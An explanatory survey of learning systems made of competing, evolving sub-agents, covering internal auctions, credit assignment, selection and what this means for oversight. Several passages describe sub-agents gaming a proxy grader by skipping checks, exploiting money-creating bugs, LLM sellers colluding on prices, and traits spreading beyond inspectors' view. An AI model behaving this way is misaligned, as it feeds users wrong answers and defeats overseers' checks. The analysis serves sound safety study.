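# Learning systems made of competing, evolving sub-agents, and the problem of overseeing them

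## What these systems are

A learning system made of sub-agents is an AI system that divides its work among many components, called sub-agents, and learns at least in part by changing which ones it contains. Each sub-agent senses its situation, decides and acts, and the system can copy, alter or remove one without changing the others. The sub-agents present at one time are called the population, and a sub-agent that does well on some part of the task, or in some kind of situation, is called a specialist. Sub-agents compete for the right to act. The system makes altered copies of those that do well and removes the rest, so the population eventually consists largely of sub-agents that no engineer wrote.

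Researchers have built such systems out of simple rules since the 1970s, and more recently out of large language models, the text-generating neural networks behind today's chatbots. They are attractive because narrow components can together finish work that none of them could finish alone, and nobody has to plan in advance how they fit together. But engineers are then responsible for a system whose parts they did not design and whose membership keeps changing.

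Answering questions about company filings is a useful example. *Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu, 2025) uses 537 questions collected from finance professionals to test whether language models can do the work of a junior analyst. To answer one of them, a model must work out by what percentage the revenue of Lam Research, a maker of chip-making equipment, beat or missed the midpoint of management's forecast in each quarter of 2024. This takes at least eight figures, a forecast and a result for each quarter, spread across several documents. The benchmark provides four tools: a general web search, a search of EDGAR (the US securities regulator's public database of filings), a tool that stores the text of a web page, and a tool that fetches material from that store.

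They gave all four tools to a single model. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) took 50 questions from the same benchmark, 30 for training and 20 for testing, and gave each sub-agent only one tool. The filings specialist can find Lam's quarterly reports but cannot store their text, while the page reader can store a report but needs an address that it cannot search for itself. No sub-agent can answer the question alone, so success depends on which of them acts and when.

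### Competition and selection

Two processes run in such a system at different speeds. The faster one is competition for the right to act. At any step of the Lam question, several specialists may be able to do something useful, and a contest (an auction, in the system Qi and colleagues built) picks one of them. The winner acts, the situation changes, and the contest starts again. The specialists' instructions stay the same throughout.

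Selection is a slower process in which the system periodically removes sub-agents with a poor record and replaces them with altered versions of existing ones. A generation is the period between two rounds of selection, and a lineage is a sub-agent together with its ancestors and descendants. The filings specialist started with little more than an instruction to find relevant filings. After training, its lineage had instructions to identify the exact company, filing type and fiscal period, and to distinguish company-wide totals from figures for a single segment. A language model wrote these instructions while copying sub-agents, and the sub-agents that carried them survived.

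Either process can run without the other. When Qi and colleagues test a trained population, auctions still decide who acts, but payments, removals and births stop. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), twenty sub-agents evolve without competing for turns. They all answer the same arithmetic problem in each round, and only a sub-agent's account balance determines whether it stays. The separation matters when something goes wrong, because a better contest would fix a bad answer caused by a poor choice of who acted, but not one caused by what the population has become.

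Competition alone does not produce evolution. Biologists and philosophers usually give three conditions for evolution by natural selection: individuals differ (variation), their differences affect how well they survive and reproduce (unequal reproduction), and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (inheritance). Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, traces perhaps the most commonly cited version of this list to Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*. None of the conditions mentions genes, so they also apply to software. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, discuss an argument by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry that digital systems now have replication, heredity, variation and selection, which is Lewontin's list with replication counted separately.

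Fitness here means the number of descendants a sub-agent leaves, not how useful it is. Designers choose a score, called the proxy, to decide which sub-agents are paid or survive, and hope it tracks what they want. A sub-agent that leaves many copies in some other way is still fit.

The experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues shows what each condition contributes. Every sub-agent ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in its system prompt, the standing instruction read before each problem. The same model created new sub-agents by rewriting a parent's prompt, with an instruction to vary it but no stated goal. In two versions, a market bankrupted some sub-agents, and the parents came from the five most profitable. In a third, the neutral condition, the experimenters removed two sub-agents at random each round and also chose the parents at random. Some prompts still left more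 copies than others, but this was due to luck and not to the prompts' traits.

After 25 rounds, an average of 6.7 of the 20 founding lineages survived in the neutral condition, compared with 5.1 in the market that fined wrong answers and 1.3 in the market that charged for every token (a fragment of text) the model wrote. Chance alone had therefore eliminated about two thirds of the founding lineages in the neutral condition. Accuracy in that condition rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, the change was not statistically significant, but the experimenters could not rule out that the model tends to rewrite prompts in a particular direction. A population can lose most of its lineages, and perhaps change its behaviour, without selection, so anyone who credits selection with a change needs a neutral baseline for comparison.

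The conditions also allow variation to be directed. In the system of Qi and colleagues, when a sub-agent goes bankrupt, a language model may write an amended version to try to correct the failure, so even a failed sub-agent can leave a successor.

### What a sub-agent can be

The word covers four different things, which differ most in what a descendant inherits. Two terms from the philosophy of biology help distinguish them. *Units and Levels of Selection*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a replicator as an entity that produces copies of itself, and an interactor as an entity that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole, so that selection acts on it directly. In a rabbit, the replicators are roughly the genes and the interactor is roughly the rabbit. In software, the replicator and the interactor are sometimes the same thing and sometimes very different things.

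In the oldest form of these systems, each sub-agent is a small program, often a single rule that links a condition to an action. The same text both acts and passes to the next generation. In *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025) study agents that choose their actions through an internal market of such sub-agents. They state explicitly that the sub-agents are programs and do not maximise any utility of their own. They also see an advantage in simple programs, because a search through simple candidates finds valuable ones quickly.

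A sub-agent can also be a policy, which is a rule for turning observations into actions. Here the policy is a neural network with its own weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The sub-agent's descendants can start from a copy of those weights and train further, so they inherit what the parent learned during its lifetime, which animal offspring mostly do not. Nobody can tell what they inherited simply by reading the weights.

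Both of the 2026 experiments above use a third form, a prompt on a shared frozen model, whose weights never change. In the filings example, one prompt determines when a specialist should come forward and another determines what it should do. Zong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems*, treat any agent as a model plus a "harness" of components such as prompts, memory and tools, and count two agents as distinct even when only the harness differs. A prompt is easy to copy, and because it is all that a new sub-agent inherits, a person can read the whole inheritance in a minute. But most of the behaviour comes from the frozen model, and Qi and colleagues concede that a population that can change only its prompts may stall on tasks that call for new skills.

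The fourth form is the hypothesis that groups of circuits inside one trained network behave like competing sub-agents. A circuit is a set of connected units that performs some function. The nearest thing to support is a proof by Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh that for any fully connected network of a standard type, there is a market that computes the same output. Their proof treats the numbers at each layer as the state of the world, and applying the next layer's weights as one sub-agent's action. The sub-agent at the last layer receives a reward that falls as the network's error grows.

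The proof's weakness as evidence for the hypothesis is that it gives starting wealth only to sub-agents whose weights already match the finished network. It shows that a market can express what a network computes, but whether training ever creates such a market remains open. Ordinary training adjusts all the weights together, each by a small step that reduces the error, and never overwrites one part with an altered copy of another. Because the parts don't inherit from one another, evolution inside a network is only an analogy.

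### Pipelines, ensembles and mixtures of experts

Many AI systems have specialised parts but do not evolve. In a hand-designed agent pipeline, an engineer writes the roles and fixes their order. For example, a searcher passes documents to a reader, which passes figures to a writer. If the final answer is wrong, the engineer edits one of the roles. An ensemble gives the whole question to several models and combines their answers by vote or average. The models differ so that their errors partly cancel, but none needs to be descended from another.

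A mixture-of-experts model comes closer. It is a single network with many blocks, called experts, and a small router that sends each fragment of text to a few of them. The experts compete for work in a sense, and they can specialise. However, one training process adjusts the router and experts together, and the number of experts normally stays fixed. An expert that the router rarely uses learns little, but training does not remove it or create new experts from the heavily used ones.

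Inheritance distinguishes these systems from ordinary multi-agent systems, and it is easy to introduce. An engineer who tries five variants of a pipeline's search prompt, discards all but the best and has a model rewrite that one is already evolving prompts, even if the system's diagram hasn't changed. To separate the effect of selection from the effect of having several agents, Qi and colleagues included a comparison group whose members debate but face no auctions, bankruptcies or births.

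### Where they come from, and how common they are

The idea is much older than language models. Oliver Selfridge's Pandemonium (1959) recognised patterns using "demons" that each shouted when they detected their own feature, and a decision demon that picked the loudest. John Holland's classifier systems, in the 1970s and 1980s, added bidding by rules for the chance to post messages on a shared board, as Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh recount. Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986) proposed a similar theory of thought, in which intelligence arises from many simple agents with no central reasoner. Jürgen Schmidhuber then let sub-agents set their own bids and kept the total credit constant, and in the 1990s Eric Baum enforced strict property rights among sub-agents in an artificial economy called the Hayek machine. League training, which DeepMind used in 2019 for its StarCraft player AlphaStar,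 made whole neural networks the competitors. As Zong and colleagues summarise it, the main agents improved by playing against "exploiters" that targeted their weaknesses and against past versions that kept them from forgetting. Evolutionary search over prompts followed in 2023 with tools such as PromptBreeder. By October 2026 there were populations of coding agents with family trees. In the main run of *The View from Nowhere* (2026), the best score rose from 40 to 45 out of 60 programming tasks over ten generations of two children each, though the median child scored only 41.

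The agent systems that people use involve less evolution among competing sub-agents than the term "self-evolving" suggests. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) defines a self-evolving agent as one that modifies its parameters, context, tools or structure based on its own experience in order to do better later. A single agent that rewrites its own memory can qualify without producing descendants. Population-based methods are one of three families in the survey's scheme, alongside learning from reward and learning from demonstrations. The survey describes fully autonomous self-evolution as an aspiration and not yet the norm.

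Zong and colleagues (2026) also define co-evolution broadly, as two units that keep changing under pressure from each other. Their definition requires no copying or removal. They sort the field into three stages. Humans still design the rules of change in the first two. In the third, which is only emerging, a system revises those rules itself. Qi and colleagues observe that language-model agents are typically engineered carefully for a particular domain.

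On this evidence, most agent systems in use are assembled, and some also update themselves. The populations that clearly meet all of Lewontin's conditions are two small experiments, one with twenty prompts and the other with ten to seventeen sub-agents in its successful scientific-research episodes. More such populations would be easy to build, since Pilgrim and colleagues needed only an off-the-shelf model, an instruction to rewrite a prompt and a rule for bankruptcy.

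Anyone who builds or supervises such a population faces three questions. The first is whether it will settle into competent specialists, cycle without making progress, or fill up with members that exploit the work of others. The second is what its members will come to pursue. Selection favours whatever leaves descendants, and a capable sub-agent might become a learned optimiser, a trained component that itself searches for ways to reach some objective. The third is whether overseers, meaning the people and tools that test, watch and correct the system, can tell what a population is doing once descendants have replaced the sub-agents they recently examined.

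## How sub-agents compete for control and are paid

Whether a population develops competent specialists depends heavily on how it pays them. When a system answers the Lam question, the grader marks only the final answer, although several specialists worked on it. Credit assignment means deciding how much each sub-agent contributed to a result, and a system that does this badly will pay the wrong sub-agents and later copy them. A line of systems, from Holland's classifiers to the language-model economy of Qi and colleagues, assigns credit by letting sub-agents buy and sell the right to act.

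### One auction, step by step

*Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes the auction inside the Hayek machine. At each step, every sub-agent reads the current state of the task and simulates its own program to see where its actions would lead. It then returns a number estimating the resulting state's value, and bids that number or its entire wealth, whichever is smaller. The highest bidder pays its bid to the winner of the previous auction and carries out its actions. It keeps any reward from the world at that point, and also receives the winning bid from the next auction.

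A winner therefore buys the task in one state and sells it in another. Suppose A finds Lam's filings, B stores their text and C works out the answer. They bid 2, 5 and 8 in turn, and the grader pays 10 for a correct answer.

| Sub-agent | Pays | Receives | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 (leaves the system) | 5 from B | +3 |
| B | 5 to A | 8 from C | +3 |
| C | 8 to B | 10 from the grader | +2 |

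No sub-agent acted before A, so A's payment of 2 leaves the system. The three together net 8, which is the grader's 10 minus that first payment. In general, the winner at step t nets rₜ + bₜ₊₁ − bₜ, where r is the reward at that step and b is the winning bid. Every bid after the first passes from one sub-agent to another, so these bids cancel out over the whole task. A receives nothing directly from the grader, but it profits because B will pay for a state in which somebody has already found the filings.

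Now suppose a newcomer, D, outbids C with 9, but answers without checking the fiscal period, so the grader pays it only 6. D loses 3, while B sells for 9 and nets 4, one more than before. The population nets 4 instead of 8. If D entered with a wealth of 10, it now has 7. D cannot bid more than it owns, so C wins the next time with its usual 8. A few such losses bankrupt a sub-agent, and the system removes it.

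Competition also pushes bids up towards what a state is worth. C's profit of 2 leaves room for an equally skilled rival to bid 9 and still earn 1. As rivals enter, the winning bid for the last step approaches 10, which raises the price B can get, and so on back to the first step. If success were certain, all three bids would end up near 10. Early bids stay lower when the first sub-agents to act cannot count on a good answer. *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (Baum, 1996) lists as one effect of its price mechanism that the market price comes to approximate the future reward from using a given sub-agent.

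Qi and colleagues keep the payments but simplify the bids. The highest bid wins among the sub-agents whose prompts make them eligible. Each sub-agent receives a permanent bid when it first becomes eligible, set slightly above the highest competing bid, which guarantees it one trial. Qi and colleagues also tried bids chosen by a language model, a single bid for all sub-agents, and bids proportional to wealth, but the permanent bid worked best. The drawback is that a specialist bids the same for easy and hard questions.

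They prove that fixed bids can still track value. In a situation that keeps recurring, the highest bid among the permanent survivors never exceeds what the best available specialist can expect to receive, and falls short of it by at most the small premium that newcomers add. This is because sub-agents that bid too much go bankrupt, while those that bid too little can be outbid. The proof assumes that a near-best specialist always has some chance of appearing, and that what a sub-agent receives in that situation follows a stable pattern. The second assumption is strong for an evolving population, since a sub-agent's receipts include the next winner's bid, which can change whenever a new bidder arrives.

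The measured benefit of the auction is small. On twenty test questions about company filings, the full system averaged 52.5% and a version without auctions averaged 48.0%, a difference of less than one question per run.

### Baum's conditions

Baum wanted a payment scheme in which a sub-agent could get rich only by making the whole system more productive. Baum and Durdanovic give three conditions for this, citing Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Comparative Ecology*, who compared ecosystems, markets and a learning program called EURISKO as ways to evolve competent systems:

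- Some sub-agent owns everything that matters.
- Sub-agents trade only voluntarily.
- Trades between sub-agents conserve money, so that whatever one pays, another receives.

The Hayek machine meets the ownership condition by auctioning the whole task to a single agent. Only the owner can act on the task, collect its reward and sell it. The owner can refuse to sell by outbidding the other agents, which costs it nothing because it pays the bid to itself.

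Suppose a newcomer makes money. Trades conserve money, so its gain must come from other sub-agents or from the world. It cannot take anything by force, and a rational trading partner accepts only deals that leave it better off. So if the newcomer and its partners all profit, the extra money must have come from the world.

But a newcomer can also hurt a competitor it never trades with. In the example, C pays 8 for a state that brings in 10. A copy of C could bid 9 and earn 1 while the world still pays 10, and C would lose its business. C is protected only once it bids close to 10, because a newcomer then has to get more than 10 out of the world to make a profit. The argument therefore requires incumbents to bid roughly what a state is worth to them. Baum made the comparison explicit in the 1996 version of the claim, in which newcomers can enter if and only if their expected utility is greater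 than that of their direct competitors.

In a 1998 manifesto, whose abstract appears in Emergent Epistemology Salon's *Manifesto for an Evolutionary Economics of Intelligence* (2007), Baum likened his result to the First Theorem of Welfare Economics. According to that theorem, under certain assumptions, a competitive market leaves no way to make one trader better off without making another worse off. One assumption is that traders know what is good for them. The Hayek machine's programs begin as random code, so they don't meet this assumption. Baum and Durdanovic expect bankruptcy to make up for this, since a sub-agent that keeps trading at a loss runs out of money, and in the limit only those that work together to extract money from the world survive. Before the population reaches that limit, sub-agents like B can still profit from the mistakes of sub-agents like D.

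Ownership also creates two problems. An owner that can keep the task for free by outbidding everyone may do nothing useful with it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest charging the owner a small rent, a fixed fraction of its wealth at every step. Selling the whole task at once also means only one sub-agent can act at a time. They propose splitting the state into separate "goods" so that many sub-agents can each own and work on a part. But they leave open how prices would form in such a market, and how to divide a state that the sub-agents can observe only in part.

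### Shared rewards in classifier systems

When no sub-agent clearly owns the reward, one can profit by harming the system. In Holland's classifier systems, many rules are active at once, and the system usually shares the reward among them. If four rules are active when the reward is 10, each receives 2.5. A fifth rule that interferes with the others and cuts the reward to 9 still receives 1.8, simply because it was active at payout. Baum and Durdanovic describe this as a tragedy of the commons, in which each user of a shared resource gains by overusing it and all of them lose. Citing a 1989 review by Wilson and Goldberg, they note that classifier systems rarely sustained chains of more than a few rules.

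Bids also set both the order in which rules act and the amount sub-agents earn, and these two uses can conflict. A person writing rules would naturally give an urgent rule a high bid so that it goes first. But a sub-agent's income is the bid of whoever follows it, so it survives only if its successors bid more than it does on average. An urgent rule followed by routine ones would run out of money. Many programs a person could write in the rule language are therefore unstable as economies. The first version of the Hayek machine used similar rules and had the same problem. It solved large puzzles only when the experimenters also rewarded partial progress.

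### The Hayek machine on Blocks World

Baum and Durdanovic tested a later version on Blocks World, a long-standing benchmark for planning programs. Each problem has four stacks of coloured blocks. One is a template, n blocks high, and the other three together hold the same blocks in random order. The learner must rebuild the template on one particular stack, moving one block at a time from the top of a stack, and then declare that it has finished. It receives a reward of n if the copy is correct and nothing otherwise. With only three stacks to work on, reaching a buried block can take a long series of moves, as in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

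The population began as random programs on one-block problems, and the problems got larger as the population improved. The best run solved almost 90% of problems with templates of 200 blocks in three colours. Hundreds of sub-agents acted in turn on each problem, each making tens of moves, and the reward came only at the end. Training took about a week on a 450 MHz Pentium II, and the trained system then solved a new 200-block problem in a few seconds.

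In a population of 1,000 or more sub-agents, three recognisable kinds evolved without anyone designing the division of labour. Cleaners remove blocks from the target stack. Stackers, by far the most common, shuffle blocks around and add several to the target stack. Closers declare the task finished. All three bid roughly A × NumCorrect + B, where NumCorrect is the number of blocks at the bottom of the target stack that match the template, and A and B are close to constant for each sub-agent.

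This formula makes the sub-agents act in a sensible order. At the start, a wrong block near the bottom of the target stack keeps NumCorrect low, so everyone bids low and a cleaner wins because its B is positive. Once the wrong blocks are gone, the stackers compete. Each bids on the state that its moves would produce, so the one that would add the most correct blocks wins. When the stack is complete, any further change would lower NumCorrect, and a closer wins. The system still fails on some problems, for example when the next block it needs lies under five or ten others and no sub-agent can make progress.

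The rival methods that Baum and Durdanovic tried solved templates of at most eight blocks. They had written the NumCorrect function by hand and supplied it to the Hayek machine. The rival that reached eight blocks, a small neural network, also had NumCorrect, and it worked on an easier version of the task in which the experimenters announced when the stack was complete. Without NumCorrect, the Hayek machine solved problems of about 50 blocks, while the best rival solved only four-block problems. When given an extra instruction that chose at random between two pieces of code, the Hayek machine learned NumCorrect on its own, but it then ran perhaps 100 times more slowly and reached only 20 blocks in a week. Its advantage over the rivals is large with or without the supplied function. But the rivals were learning methods of the 1990s, and planning programs that were given the goal could already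 solve an easier 100-block version in 11 minutes.

A second example comes from Rush Hour, a sliding-block game in which the player has to free a marked car from a traffic jam. On one puzzle, the successive winning bids were 6.749, 7.369, 9.208, 13.741 and 13.853, and the last winner then received 13 from the world. The same sub-agent won the last two auctions, so it paid the final bid to itself. It had bought the puzzle for 13.741 and so lost 0.741, while the three before it gained 0.620, 1.839 and 4.533. That sub-agent survived because it made money on other puzzles. Across all runs, the machine solved 15 of the game's 40 puzzles, and at most nine in any one run.

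On Rubik's Cube it learned to unscramble about half of the cube and then stopped improving. Each further step needed a longer piece of code to make progress without undoing earlier work, and random variation became exponentially less likely to find it. Good credit assignment could not solve this problem, because it can reward a useful program only after variation has produced one.

### Breaking the rules on purpose

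The control runs come closer to testing Baum's theory. In 1994 Wilson had suggested that a classifier system should choose its winner at random, with probabilities proportional to the bids. Baum and Durdanovic put this rule into the Hayek machine and changed nothing else. The modified system never solved problems of more than six blocks, even with NumCorrect, and made no progress on Rubik's Cube. Under this rule an owner can't reliably keep the task by outbidding the others, so its ownership is no longer secure. The rule also sometimes gives control to low bidders, and those errors accumulate over hundreds of auctions. Either effect could explain the failure, and the runs don't show how much each contributed.

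They also broke the conservation of money. When new sub-agents brought in money from outside, or bugs in the code created it, the population immediately learned to exploit the source and stopped cooperating on the puzzles. When money drained away too fast, the economy collapsed into essentially random sub-agents. The tax on computation, which made slow programs pay for their running time, also drained money, so it had to stay under a tiny limit per instruction. The published code charges one millionth of a unit. Baum and Durdanovic describe these collapses without giving scores, but the bugs had the same effect as the planned changes, which makes the finding more convincing.

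### Second-price auctions

In the Hayek machine the winner pays its own bid, which gives a rational sub-agent a reason to bid less than the state is worth. If C can earn 10 from a state and its best rival bids 6, C does best to bid just over 6. B, which produced the state, then receives about 6 for something worth 10, and sub-agents earlier in the chain are underpaid too.

*Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) replaces this rule with a second-price (Vickrey) auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. C now pays 6 whether it bids 7 or 10. Since the state is worth 10 to C, bidding less can only make it miss a profitable purchase, and bidding more can only make it buy at a loss. If C knows what the state is worth, its best strategy is to bid that value, whatever the others bid.

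A chain of such auctions can create money, because the sub-agent that acted last receives the highest of the next bids, but the next winner pays only the second-highest. If B acted last and C bids 100 against a rival's 6, B receives 100 while C pays 6, and the other 94 units are new money. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble, and it violates Baum's conservation condition. They prevent it by including at least two copies of every sub-agent. The copies are worth the same in every state, so when both bid honestly, the highest and second-highest bids are equal and the winner pays what the seller receives.

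They prove that if every agent in such a society bids the true long-run value of its own action, the result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by changing its strategy alone. When all agents bid this way, the society as a whole acts optimally. This is weaker than the result for a single auction, because a state's value to C now depends on what later buyers will bid. If those buyers bid badly, honest bidding may no longer be C's best choice.

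The good equilibrium need not be the only one. Chang and colleagues give the example of two sub-agents whose actions are worth 1 and 2. If the worse one bids 100 and the better one bids 0, neither gains by changing its bid. The worse one wins and pays nothing, and the better one would have to pay 100 to win something worth 2. Chang and colleagues expect copies of each sub-agent to help by adding competition during learning. But a bad equilibrium is still possible with two copies of each, when one copy of the worse sub-agent bids 100 and the other three bid 0.

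Their experiments show that copies matter in practice. In one test, a society had to move along a row of six positions to reach a reward of 0.8 at the far end within 20 steps. None of the three societies without copies found the best policy. In two, bids fell close to zero, and in the third, the sub-agent that moved the wrong way outbid the one that moved the right way. Copies alone were not enough, because the learned bids were partly random and two copies rarely bid the same amount. The version that learned fastest also paid the seller only the second-highest bid, so no money could appear even when the copies bid different amounts.

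The proof does not show that learning reaches the equilibrium, and Chang and colleagues call the learning dynamics of such societies an open problem. Their sub-agents also learned how to bid but never died or reproduced. In an evolving population, one copy can mutate or go bankrupt while the other does not, which ends the equality of their bids. Anyone who combined this design with selection would have to keep restoring the pairs.

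Collusion among sub-agents is another weak point. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of rules that give self-interested participants a reason to behave well, notes that language models acting as sellers reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. It adds that the usual definitions of a collusion-proof mechanism do not cover this. Bidders that learned to keep bids low in the same way would underpay everyone earlier in the chain. Qi and colleagues conclude that bankruptcy in their own economy removes a cartel only if its members as a group lose money to outsiders, because payments within the cartel cancel out.

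### Paying for the difference a sub-agent makes

Credit can also be assigned without a market. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) start from a score for the whole system, which they call the world utility, and ask what private reward to give each learning agent to make that score high. They point out that designers of artificial agents have more freedom than economic regulators, who must work with people's existing desires. If designers can choose what each agent learns to maximise, they don't need an auction to make the agent honest.

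Their proposal, now usually called a difference reward, pays agent i G − G₋ᵢ, where G is the collective score with everyone present and G₋ᵢ is the score with agent i removed. Agent i can't affect G₋ᵢ, so if the other agents stay as they are, any change that raises its reward by 1 also raises the collective score by 1. The harmful rule in the classifier example, which cut the payment from 10 to 9 and still collected 1.8, would receive −1. A rule that was present at payout but didn't affect the payment would receive nothing.

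In the filings example, suppose the system gets no answer without A or without B, and the careless D takes over and earns 6 if C is absent. A and B each receive 10, and C receives 4. The total is 24 for a result worth 10, so these rewards cannot also serve as wealth in an economy that conserves money, but they work as training signals for agents that learn separately.

Duplicates cause more trouble. If the population contains two equally good copies of C, removing either one changes nothing, so both receive zero. A designer who removed every sub-agent with a reward of zero would delete both and leave the job to D. Copies help keep prices accurate in the society of Chang and colleagues, but here they would hide each other's value.

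Difference rewards also require knowing what would have happened without each sub-agent. If no formula gives the answer, the designer has to rerun the task with each sub-agent removed in turn. With seventeen sub-agents, that means seventeen extra runs per task, and more if results vary from run to run, as they do with language models. An auction needs only one run because it uses bids instead of these comparisons. The guarantee for difference rewards also covers only one agent changing at a time. Changes by two agents may each help alone but do harm together.

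### When the world's payment is a proxy

All of these schemes assume that the reward from the environment is correct. That was safe in Blocks World, because the program that gave the reward could check every block, so a high score meant a correctly copied stack. Few tasks for language models can be checked so exactly.

Suppose the grader of the filings questions pays 10 for any confident answer with a citation, right or wrong. C spends 1 on computation to check the fiscal period, so it loses money on any bid above 9. A sub-agent E that skips the check can bid 9.5 for the last step and still make a profit. E owns the task when it acts, B sells to it willingly, and no money appears or disappears between them. All of Baum's conditions hold, and E displaces C. In a second-price society at the optimal equilibrium, sub-agents would still bid the true value of satisfying this grader. A difference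 reward would also pay E for any points it added to the score.

Wolpert and Tumer make this point about money more generally. A system of trade that raises one measure of collective success must lower some others, most obviously the negative of that measure. They treat it as an open question which measures benefit from money-based rewards, and warn that organising the system like an economy is likely to give poor results for the others.

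## How selection changes the population

Payments shape the population because the system uses sub-agents' balances, or some other score, to decide which ones to remove and which to copy. If every sub-agent stayed in the population regardless of its balance, payments would have little lasting effect.

### One round of selection

The Hayek machine uses a few rules to select sub-agents by wealth. In each auction, every sub-agent whose wealth exceeds ten times a fixed starting sum creates a mutated copy of itself. The parent gives the child the starting sum and afterwards collects a tenth of the child's profits plus a small constant. The system removes a sub-agent if and only if its wealth falls below the starting sum, and returns any remaining money to the parent. Because a child begins with exactly that sum, it is removed if it makes a net loss on its first task.

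This population has no set size and grows as long as its members make money. The starting sum is zero until a sub-agent earns a reward, so random programs can reproduce freely at the beginning. After that, it equals the largest reward earned so far. Baum and Durdanovic found that varying the parent's share of the child's profits between zero and a quarter made little difference.

New sub-agents often fail, so a population performs worse while it keeps producing them. Baum and Durdanovic therefore scored their system only on problems where no new sub-agent had appeared, and pointed out that anyone could get this better performance at any time by pausing the creation of new ones.

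### The Price equation

Removal and copying can transform a population even when no sub-agent in it ever changes. An equation published by George Price in 1970 splits the change in a population's average trait into two parts:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is the value of some trait in one sub-agent, for example 1 if its prompt contains a certain instruction and 0 if not. The population average of z is z̄, and Δz̄ is its change from one generation to the next. The relative fitness w is the number of descendants a sub-agent leaves, divided by the average number. *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations* counts a sub-agent that survives as one of its own descendants.

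The selection term, Cov(w, z), is the covariance of fitness and trait. It is positive when sub-agents with more of the trait leave more descendants. In the transmission term, E(w Δz), Δz is the difference between a parent's trait and the average trait of its offspring, and E is the average over all parents. Multiplying Δz by w gives more weight to parents with more offspring. *Price's equation made clear* explains that the equation is an identity that follows from the definitions. Using it to make predictions requires measuring or assuming the fitnesses.

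Suppose 100 sub-agents in a population of 1,000 carry a trait. Each carrier leaves 1.5 descendants on average, and every other sub-agent leaves 1. The next generation has 150 carriers and 900 others, so the carriers' share rises from 10% to 14.3%. In the Price equation, average fitness is 1.05, a carrier's relative fitness is 1.5/1.05, or about 1.43, and the covariance is 0.1 × 1.43 − 0.1, or about 0.043. The copies are exact, so the transmission term is zero and the covariance equals the whole change, according to *The Price Equation Program*.

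| Generation | Share carrying the trait |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 14.3% |
| 5 | 46% |
| 10 | 86.5% |

The trait spreads slowly at first and fastest near the middle, with its share rising ten percentage points between the fifth and sixth generations. It goes from unusual to normal in the population, even though an inspector who compared every sub-agent with its parent would find no difference at any point.

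Imperfect copying changes the outcome. Suppose each generation replaces the last entirely, and one in five of the carriers' offspring fails to inherit the trait. Of the 150 offspring, 120 have it, so the share rises only to 11.4%. Selection adds 4.3 percentage points and transmission removes 2.9. If this continues, the share levels off at 40%, where the carriers' advantage over the average just offsets the losses. If copying instead tends to add a trait, the trait will spread even if it brings no advantage.

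Chance also contributes to the covariance, as it did in Pilgrim and colleagues' neutral condition. A positive covariance in one run of a small population therefore doesn't show that the trait helped.

### Choosing the parents

Systems differ most in how they pick parents. The Hayek machine picks parents by their wealth, which suits populations of specialists. A sub-agent that can only search for filings would fail any test of the whole task, but it can still earn money from sub-agents that use what it finds. The weakness is that a sub-agent that did well on earlier tasks can stay rich and keep breeding for some time after it has stopped being useful.

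Breeding from scores is simpler. Every candidate takes the same test and the best become parents, which works well when each candidate can attempt the whole task. But strict selection on one score quickly reduces variety. If the top fifth of 1,000 candidates become parents and each leaves five exact copies, the single best candidate has 625 copies after four rounds and fills the population after five. Many systems reduce this effect by drawing a few candidates at random and copying the best of them, which sometimes lets a middling candidate become a parent.

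Quality-diversity search makes candidates compete only within a niche. In MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, designers choose a few descriptive features, such as the length of an answer and the number of searches behind it, and divide the possible values into a grid. Each cell holds the best candidate found so far with those features. The system makes an altered copy of a candidate from the grid, tests it, and places it in the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or the copy outscores the occupant. A slow, thorough prompt can therefore survive without outscoring a quick one. However, variety can still disappear in any feature the designers didn't think to measure. In an auction economy, niches form without a grid, because a filings specialist competes only with sub-agents that bid in the same situations.

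A system can also keep an archive of every ancestor and let any of them become a parent. This helps when an early variant with a mediocre score turns out to be a step towards something better, or when a line of improvements reaches a dead end. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, uses such an archive. However, an unwanted trait can return from an archived ancestor after the trait has vanished from the current generation, so an overseer who wants to remove it has to search the archive as well.

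### An economy of prompts

Qi and colleagues' system is the most detailed recent example of breeding from wealth. Each sub-agent runs on the same frozen model and has a fixed bid, a balance and two prompts. During training, the system runs a task, pays the reward to the last sub-agent to act, and removes any that have run out of money. If it removed any, it restores the survivors' balances to what they were before the task and runs the task again, until no sub-agent goes bankrupt or it reaches a limit on attempts. Survivors therefore don't keep their losses from a run in which a partner went bankrupt.

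Each sub-agent also pays rent every few tasks. A sub-agent that never acts has no losses, so without rent it could stay in the population forever.

Most new sub-agents are derived from the richest or the poorest ones. When a sub-agent goes bankrupt, the system may replace it with a mutated copy of the richest one or an amended version of the bankrupt one. At regular intervals, the system also adds a batch of mutated copies of the richest and amended versions of the poorest. If the population still falls below a minimum size, the system adds altered copies of the founding prompts.

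Successful sub-agents have difficulty staying successful because each newcomer outbids its rivals at its first auction. A child of the richest sub-agent usually bids in the same situations as its parent, offers slightly more, and wins the auctions its parent would have won.

### What the economy achieved

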